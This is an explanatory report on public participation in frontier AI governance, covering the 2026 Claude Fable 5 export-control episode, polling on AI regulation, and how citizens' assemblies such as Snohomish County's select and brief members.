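# Public participation and democratic control over advanced AI

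## What public control of AI means and who decides now

Public participation in AI policy means that people who neither build AI systems nor hold public office try to influence how companies and governments develop and use them. Democratic control is stronger. It means that the people affected by a decision can make it themselves or remove those who make it for them. Both ideas come up most often in discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A few of them and the American and Chinese governments make most of the decisions about frontier AI.

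People have long been able to vote, send comments to agencies, speak at planning hearings and sue. Newer methods include citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. In a citizens' assembly, which some US places call a civic assembly, residents chosen by lottery study an issue, discuss it and recommend policy. Choosing people this way is called sortition, and organizers usually adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced information and time to discuss the issue, and then surveys them again. AI companies began experimenting with similar forms of public input around 2023.

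### The decisions behind one model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a useful case study because a dispute in its first weeks made an unusual amount of the decision-making public.

Anthropic decided to train the model and chose how much compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) to use. The company answers to its board and owners for such choices, and the public has no formal say in them. US federal law requires no license to train a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not change this. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

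Anthropic also writes the rules for how its models behave, in a model constitution, a written set of principles that a company uses to train an AI model. The public has had a small part in this once. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for Anthropic, and that one clause from that exercise was used to train a model the company later deployed. A second layer of rules is outside the model, in classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set these to refuse many harmless cybersecurity requests too, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Deciding how much to inconvenience some people for the safety of others is the sort of judgment that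 legislatures usually make.

The government became involved at the release stage. Under the June 2 order, developers may voluntarily give federal agencies early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On June 12, the administration used a different power, imposing export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use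 of export control powers of its kind.

A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards triggered the controls. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of compute for testing. The controls ended on June 30. Everyone who had a part in the outcome worked for the government, Anthropic or one of Anthropic's business partners.

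Accounts differ on whether the US government now approves AI models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

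The public cannot read the written rules that might settle who decides. In August, the White House finished its framework for testing frontier models, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to leaked details, the framework covers closed models but exempts open ones, whose files anyone can download. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found that it does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model under review. On September 9, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right had called for the framework's publication. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it was still unpublished.

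Outsiders also can't easily check the test results. The small Commerce Department center that assesses new models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Britain has its own testing body, but Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes American pressure to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. In September, six companies signed safety commitments with the president, which the parties called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is sticking with self-regulation.

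At this stage, the public does have its ordinary vote for president and legislators, but two things dilute it. Super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, give wealthy donors more influence in campaigns. Congress can also override laws that state legislators enact by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

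Once a model is released, its developer sets the terms of use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the terms for the current version, Fable 5.2. The company charges a price per million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and automatically reroutes many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models. Researchers who need the model's full abilities can apply to a verification program that Anthropic runs.

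The last link is the data centers where models run. Customers can use Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its developer, Anthropic, so Anthropic is not the only company choosing sites. In much of the United States, residents have a formal say in whether a data center is built. A large building usually needs local land-use approval, officials hold hearings before they grant it, and residents can vote those officials out. These local decisions cover the building and the land, water and power it needs, but not the model's constitution.

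### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

Many AI companies would say they already democratize AI, and in one sense they would be right. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word.

Democratizing *use* means making AI tools cheap and easy enough for everyone to use, which Microsoft had in mind when it promised to take AI out of "the ivory towers". Democratizing *development* means letting more people build and modify models. For example, over 1,000 volunteers around the world helped make BLOOM, a model that works in 46 languages. Democratizing *profits* means sharing the money AI earns more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would pledge in advance to donate part of any profits that reach a level such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratizing *governance* means giving more people influence over whether, how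 and by whom AI should be built, used and shared.

This report is about shared governance of AI, which researchers seldom mean when they write about "democratizing" it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) surveyed papers on language technology and machine learning that use the word, and found that 75% gave no goal for democratization. Where authors did give one, it was mostly wider access and use.

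The senses can conflict. An AI system that discovers drugs can also discover poisons, so a well-informed public might prefer that only licensed laboratories use it. That choice would restrict use but still be democratic. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first. They argue that wider access is good when the people it affects would choose it, and that only a democratic process can establish whether they would. By the same reasoning, secret limits on who may use a model and a company's unilateral decision to release one without restrictions are both flawed, because nobody consulted the people affected.

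On this view, a fair process adds legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. Seger and colleagues define legitimacy a little differently, as a state in which people accept that the process was fair and well-considered. The difference matters in practice because a skilful organizer can get people to accept a process as fair without giving them a reason to.

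### Two scales of public power

The standard warning about this comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) looked at federal programs for poor neighborhoods, above all Model Cities, and ranked what officials called participation on eight rungs.

The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. In manipulation, officials seat residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support. In therapy, they treat a grievance as a defect in the person who has it. For example, after a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent home a sick baby who died that afternoon, the father complained to a local agency, whose board invited him to its child-care sessions.

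Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein calls all three tokenism. People can hear and be heard, and under placation a few get advisory seats, but officials keep the right to decide. A developer informs the public when it publishes safety test results and consults the public when it runs a survey. Arnstein's complaint that survey respondents may not know their options still applies. Poor mothers kept telling researchers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else was available. Arnstein suggests they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

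Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens power. Philadelphia's residents reached partnership, winning five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organizers and planners, and the right to hold up any plan until the city had settled its differences with them. New Haven's residents reached delegated power, with eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. No Model City reached citizen control, in which residents would have run the program outright, because elected city councils kept the final say.

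Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification, since real life might have 150 rungs and neither "citizens" nor "powerholders" are a single bloc. She also predicted in passing that big business would be among the next institutions to face such demands.

The Democracy Levels of Ovadya and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, drawing partly on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. They start from a "unilateral authority", a company or government body that can decide without meaningful checks. The level depends on how many tasks that authority has handed to a democratic process. Several examples below concern rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

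| Level | What the democratic process does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Real: Anthropic chooses which Fable 5.2 requests go to weaker models |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the authority chooses to ask and on a question it picks | Real: Anthropic's 2023 exercise on constitutional principles |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | Hypothetical: the same exercise, with criteria for rejecting principles set in advance |
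| L3 | Makes a binding decision, with no veto if the result is feasible and within the question set | Hypothetical: the same exercise, with a commitment to adopt the result |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition occurs | Hypothetical: a new round on persuasion rules whenever a company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Also governs the system itself, including when and how such processes run | Hypothetical: public bodies, checking one another, decide when to reopen the persuasion rules |

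None of the real AI cases goes above L1. For a higher-level example, Ovadya and colleagues turn to social media, where the Oversight Board that Meta set up makes binding rulings on individual posts. They place those rulings at L4 and the board's advice on general policy at L1. But nobody designed the board to represent the public, so its claim to be democratic is weak despite its power. The framework therefore has separate grades for quality and level, since binding a company to a badly run process could lock in a bad decision. The quality criteria include whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether outsiders can follow what happened.

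They also do not want a vote on everything. The case for public control is strongest where a decision burdens third parties who cannot easily opt out, and where the stakes justify the expense. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, which is roughly what Anthropic and the Commerce Department were negotiating in June.

Ovadya and colleagues consider the objection that elected governments exist to make such decisions. They agree that government action is crucial, but argue that governments move more slowly than developers, have authority only within their borders and sometimes concentrate power themselves. The Fable 5 episode is evidence against the claim about speed, since the export controls came three days after release, but it gives some support to the claim about concentrating power.

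The two scales differ most in how the public gets power. The Democracy Levels describe an authority handing it over, and the argument to companies is that they would lose less by doing so than through regulation, a forced breakup or the loss of public trust. In Arnstein's evidence, however, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it.

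### Four questions

A process can score well on either scale and still achieve little if the matter it addressed was trivial. It is more useful to ask who posed the question, who answered it, whether the result was binding or advisory, and what decision changed. The body that asked must carry out a binding result but can ignore an advisory one.

Uptake is the extent to which a government or company carries out the public's recommendations. High uptake can overstate the public's influence, because an organization may adopt recommendations it already favored. The public has influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different without the consultation. Critics use the term "participation washing" when a consultation does not change the decision but the organizer uses it to make the decision look democratic.

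In 2023, for example, Anthropic consulted a roughly representative group of Americans. The result was advisory, and its only known effect on a deployed model was one clause.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compares the signed text of the June executive order with a draft from May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners could have it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30. This sequence alone does not prove that lobbying caused the cut, although Pillsbury says the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns. If it did, the industry whose frontier models the order covers shortened the government's early access by two months from outside government, even though the White House had no obligation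 to listen.

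## What the public wants from AI policy, and whether it is competent to judge

Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults that ran from June 16 to July 19, 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Eighty percent of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". Annenberg's panel is a random sample of the population, so the result is more reliable than one from a survey website where anyone can sign up.

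Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". The other options were "at about the right pace" and "not sure". By May, 71% said AI was progressing too quickly in a YouGov poll for The Economist, as Çelebi (2026) reported in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*.

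Most Americans have little or no confidence in either of the institutions that could slow AI down, the government and the companies developing it. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 67% said they had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% said the same about US companies developing and using it responsibly. The report also notes that Democrats have become more skeptical of the government on this than Republicans. A Bentley University and Gallup poll, described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

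People draw on their own experience when judging some specific rules. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey, released in June, in which more than 73% of 2,122 adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included those who viewed AI most favorably. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 76% want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants.

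American opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports less concern in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

### How wording changes the answer

Two polls show how much support for AI regulation depends on what the pollster mentions. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be...?" and 75% wanted more regulation, with 48% choosing "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more regulated". In August, Rutgers gave people a reason for each side, and 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

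The 16-point gap probably has more than one cause. Rutgers reminded people that regulation may have drawbacks, and it also asked about strict regulation, which someone who wants only somewhat more regulation may not support. Both polls found a majority for doing more, but neither would help a legislator decide which rules to write.

Wording matters far more when the proposal is drastic. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) includes two bans, each of which it tested against two different alternatives:

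| Proposed ban | Alternative on offer | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

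So a campaigner for a ban on stronger AI could truthfully claim 63% support, and an opponent could truthfully claim it was 21%. The institute thinks voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were asking for prohibition. That seems right, but the wording made the regulated options more appealing. The mandatory standards came with a promise to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons, and the regulated data centers came with job protections such as worker retraining. The sample also came from people who had volunteered for online panels.

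President Trump's June 2 order made early government access to new models voluntary. Eight days later, 65% of these voters preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

The form of the question matters too. The same survey asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one didn't specify who would control the switch or how it would work. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes a survey from the same month that asked people to check every policy they wanted on a list. The most popular, a tax-and-dividend scheme, got 39.9%. Even so, only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

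A forced choice between caution and US progress in AI can also hide that people want both. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development, while 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Research by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, found that Americans favor US advancement in AI but give priority to rules on safety and data security.

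Polls can seem to contradict each other. When Annenberg asked in February and March who "should take the lead" on regulating AI, 52% said the federal government, 15% said state governments and 33% were not sure. But Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's collection of favorable polls, cites a result in which voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Both results can be true, because people may think a national problem needs a national law and still doubt that Washington will write a good one. The AI Policy Institute's results fit this reading: 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating.

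### How much people know and care

Many Americans say they know little about AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults, "How much do you feel you know about AI?" and 34% answered "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". When Pew asked what type of AI came to mind first, the most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% thought of robots and science fiction. Less than half a percent named AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

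Annenberg's figures suggest that fear of the unfamiliar explains little of the public's support for AI regulation. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 71% thought the government had done too little, but so did 63% of heavy users. Familiarity made a much bigger difference to people's expectations, with 54% of non-users thinking AI would be bad for the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of attitudes to EU rules, found that people with more interest in AI were more aware of the rules, but that this did not directly lead them to support regulation. Whether they thought current rules went far enough was a better predictor of support.

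People also aren't answering at random. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, and their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That is about as steady as their reports of how often they used AI, at 0.66. But views can change quickly. Opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between the surveys.

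Low priority may be a bigger problem for public influence than low knowledge. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said very urgent. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers. In February, 29% named government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026). The pattern is similar abroad. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, found that the economy, work, governance and safety came first. A politician can safely ignore a 68% majority on AI if the people in it vote on immigration and prices.

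### The case against public control

One reason to leave AI policy to officials and experts is that public opinion is uninformed and changeable. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a more fundamental objection to the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich gives five reasons against broad participation. It answers no real demand for legitimacy, and it duplicates the institutions that already govern AI. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices; one can imagine people with free evenings getting more say than people with two jobs. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others. Finally, it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to call for it.

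Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so none of this is a defense of rule by companies. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* reaches a similar position, though it is more sympathetic at the outset. It shares the goal of making AI democratically legitimate, but favors indirect oversight because direct participation could be expensive and place "a heavy civic burden" on participants. *Power to the People* (2022) adds that consultations run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, which is a fair warning about exercises like Anthropic's in 2023.

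The usual reply to the objection that the public lacks expertise is to divide the work between the public and experts. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, proposes giving residents power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and having experts work within those limits. If the same division applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 classifier, engineers would measure how many dangerous and harmless requests it blocks, and the public would decide how many blocked harmless requests are acceptable for stopping one attack.

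The division is less clear than it sounds, because somebody has to decide which options the public sees, and the AI Policy Institute's paired questions show how much that decision matters. An expert who drafts the options could have as much power as the people who choose among them.

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) argues that AI systems are political in two senses, both borrowed from the political theorist Langdon Winner. They are *incidentally* political when their design settles a dispute that a community would otherwise have to argue out. For example, Kentucky officials eventually dropped an automated system for detecting welfare fraud that made many errors, but social work there remained more automated and less skilled. AI systems are *inherently* political when they favor a particular social order and work best in it. For example, training large language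 models takes so much compute that it suits a market with a few dominant companies.

This leads to two standards of democratic control. The weaker one covers only governments' own use of AI, which must be transparent, follow validly enacted laws and answer to a supervisor independent of the executive. The stronger one covers all AI and lets the public decide whether a system should be used in a field such as child protection. Neither requires voters to approve every technical decision. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also accepts Himmelreich's point that democratic decisions take a lot of resources, and so wants to limit the number of bodies that make them. Those bodies would address the knowledge problem by hearing competing expert witnesses, since a single set of experts could capture the process.

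Elected legislatures are political too, so the fact that AI is political does not show that ordinary residents should make the decisions. Himmelreich's second objection therefore holds if existing institutions are doing the job. In the United States in 2026, they are doing it only partly. The elected government did step in over Fable 5, but the administration's testing framework is unpublished, so voters would have to find out what it contains before they could reward or punish the administration for it. Publishing the framework could fix that without a citizens' assembly. Himmelreich's approach would favor reforms of that kind, but they depend on officials being willing to make them.

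### What people learn when they deliberate

The other reply to the complaint that the public lacks knowledge is that people can learn. Deliberative polls can test this by surveying participants before and after discussion. Many people have no time to study AI policy, but this method requires only a few hundred to do so.

The best evidence comes from a poll on AI in the public sector. The project's page at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen*, lists the poll as funded by the Research Council of Norway. Participants considered three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work program and granting parole. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) found that participants were more supportive of these uses overall once they knew more about them. The researchers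 surveyed a control group, so news alone is unlikely to explain the change. Significant concerns remained, and they varied by party and social background.

This is evidence against the idea that consulting the public only amplifies its alarm. It also supports part of the case against relying on polls, since people's first answers differed from their considered ones. But greater support doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Participants may have understood the uses better, or the briefing materials may have made the uses sound good, and a comparison with a control group that never saw the materials can't show which explanation is right.

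People can still favor regulating AI after hearing arguments against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties favored all five proposals for domestic regulation, which Congress was then considering.

Participants in the Norwegian project judged particular public services, which is easier than judging how a frontier developer should test its next model. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a larger effort from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. Participants considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care,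 but did not consider generative AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a Community Forum in which the lab did cover chatbots, but its partner was Meta, which had a stake in the answers.

Whether people change their minds for good reasons is harder to measure. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation in general, compared what people said in discussions with how their groups' opinions later moved. Groups tended to shift toward positions that speakers had supported, and this tendency was stronger when the speakers had justified those positions well. It was no stronger when the arguments were novel. Competent judges would behave like this, but so might people who simply followed the most articulate speaker.

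## How a citizens' assembly on AI works

A citizens' assembly, unlike a deliberative poll, ends with written recommendations, which its members deliver to the government or organization that called it. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 assemblies and similar processes between 1986 and October 2023.

One of the newest assemblies took place in Snohomish County, Washington, a part of the Seattle metropolitan area with more than 870,000 people. Over three weekends in May and June 2026, residents chosen by lottery considered how their county government should use AI. The organizers call it the first US civic assembly on AI policy, though other countries had already held assemblies on AI. The Snohomish assembly dealt with one county's use of tools that companies had already built. An assembly on frontier AI would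 go through the same steps, and somebody could bias the result at any of them.

### Setting the question

The people who write a citizens' assembly's question can rule out answers before its members meet. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) therefore tells organizers to describe a problem without promoting a solution, and to avoid yes-or-no questions. The RSA, a British charity, recommends testing the question on residents as well as politicians, and ideally writing it with them.

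The organizer of the Snohomish County assembly, Civic Genius, is a program of the nonprofit National Civic League. It was looking for local governments to hold assemblies with, and a university center suggested two county councilmembers, Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, who already ran a project on bridging partisan divides. The council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald. Five foundations paid for the assembly.

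KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* credits the assembly partly to the station's own reporting with Cascade PBS on how local city officials used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. That reporting appeared in late August, a month after the council's vote, so it probably influenced the choice of subject more than the decision to hold an assembly. Nehring also thought AI was a good subject because the parties had not yet fixed their positions on it.

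The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* reports that the assembly was asked how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. That wording treated the decision to use AI as already made. Hillary Moralez, a member, arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether but concluded that this was "completely not an option". Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators steered the group back to the question whenever someone raised AI's environmental harms. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that the group had to focus on what the county directly controls.

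Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually attached them to the final report as an appendix. Letting members add to the agenda helps guard against a narrow question, but here the members had to argue for this addition.

### Drawing the lottery

A citizens' assembly relies on volunteers, unlike a jury, on which a court can order people to serve. Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from voter and tax records. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, and childcare was available. Payment makes it easier for people with little money or time to say yes, but most invitations still go unanswered. *Fair algorithms for selecting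 citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2% to 5%, which would mean 300 to 750 volunteers from 15,000 letters.

College graduates are especially likely to accept an invitation to join an assembly, so the volunteers don't mirror the population. Suppose 400 people volunteer for 40 seats, and 240 of them are graduates, although graduates are only 30% of the population. A simple lottery would give every volunteer a 10% chance, but about 24 of the seats would go to graduates, twice their share of the population. To correct this, organizers set quotas, in this case 12 seats for graduates and 28 for everyone else. The panel then resembles the population, but each graduate's chance of selection falls to 5% (12 in 240), while each non-graduate's rises to 17.5% (28 in 160).

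With one quota, the organizers have no further choice to make. Real assemblies set quotas for several traits, such as age, gender, education and location, so a person's chance of selection can vary greatly with the lottery method. Older software filled the panel one person at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program on data from ten real assemblies. In one of them, 404 people had volunteered for 40 seats, so the average chance was 9.9%, but the program gave at least one volunteer a chance of at most 0.11%. The people it almost never picked had several traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers.

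Flanigan and colleagues' own algorithm, LEXIMIN, instead builds a collection of whole panels that all satisfy the quotas and gives each panel a probability. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include that person. LEXIMIN sets the probabilities so that the lowest chance any volunteer has is as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

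Suppose, for example, that five people volunteer for two seats: Ann, Beth and Carl, who are graduates, and Dan and Eve, who are not. The quotas require one graduate, one non-graduate, one man and one woman. Only three panels qualify, which are Ann and Dan, Beth and Dan, and Carl and Eve. If a program draws one member at random and then a second who fits, Carl and Eve each have a 40% chance of serving, while Ann and Beth each have a 30% chance. LEXIMIN gives each panel a one-third probability, which raises the lowest chance of serving from 30% to 33%. Dan still has a 67% chance, because neither Ann nor Beth can serve with anyone else.

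In the assembly with 404 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection to 4.7%. It can't remove the inequality that the quotas create. In the example with 400 volunteers, each graduate would still have a 5% chance if the quota were exactly 12. If the quota allowed 11 to 13 graduates, LEXIMIN would always choose 13, which would raise each graduate's chance to 5.4%.

LEXIMIN leaves several ways for bias to get in:

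- **Traits without a quota.** *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee the right number of young women. Opinions can be unbalanced too. Greene Barrett describes the Snohomish panel as a cross-section by age, gender, race and geography, which would not stop people with strong feelings about AI from volunteering more often. Rhodes joined because she was "very against AI". Organizers could ask volunteers what they think of AI and set a quota for that, using a poll of the whole population.
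- **Volunteers who lie.** In the example with 400 volunteers, a graduate who claimed not to be one would have more than three times the chance of a seat. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) finds LEXIMIN vulnerable to this because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. A rule that only limits high chances has the opposite problem, since it often leaves many people with no chance at all.
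- **Organizers who rig the draw.** For a panel in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning number in public. Each volunteer could check how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

Researchers are still improving the lottery. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out that methods like LEXIMIN spread the probability over only a few panels, so some people are nearly always, or never, picked together. Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. Organizers can easily explain it as drawing 40 names, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel doesn't meet them. The software gets the same result much faster, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The method tends to include more varied combinations of traits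 than LEXIMIN, but it gives people less equal chances of being selected.

### How 40 members became 29

National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both put the Snohomish assembly at 40 members, while KNKX puts it at 29. Greene Barrett's figures explain the difference. The organizers selected 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 worked on the final recommendations, so more than a quarter of those selected were absent for that work.

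Even after a careful lottery, an assembly can become unrepresentative if some groups drop out more than others. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education. People with less money find it harder to keep attending when they fall ill or get a last-minute shift at work. If Snohomish followed this pattern, the 29 people who finished were less representative than the 40 drawn in the lottery.

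Organizers usually line up alternates, but they must choose them before they know who will be missing, and many just guess. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of absences, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On data from real assemblies, this method kept panels more representative than the usual methods did and needed fewer alternates.

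### Experts, discussion and drafting

Members who know little about AI depend heavily on the people who brief them, so whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence. The RSA reports that some British assemblies have given part of this job to an independent advisory group, and that the public can also nominate speakers. The Snohomish speakers included AI specialists from the University of Washington, a law professor, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councilmember who also works for Dell, and the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing. The last two have professional reasons to want governments to buy technology. Civic Marketplace also supported Greene Barrett's article, which may help explain the article's enthusiastic tone.

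No county employees spoke. The county executive's office said it had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, though Nehring had recommended sending IT staff. Their absence kept officials from defending their own tools, but members also couldn't question the people who used them. Members received a list of the AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, license plate readers and a program called Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this?"

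The discussion can go wrong if confident speakers dominate or facilitators push the group toward a conclusion. Civic Genius moved people between tables and had them write down their thoughts and compare them in pairs before speaking in larger groups. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends that members first agree on shared values and working rules, which they can return to when they disagree. Outsiders might also pressure members, so the OECD recommends protecting members' privacy. The reporters who sat in on the small groups in Snohomish agreed not to name the speakers.

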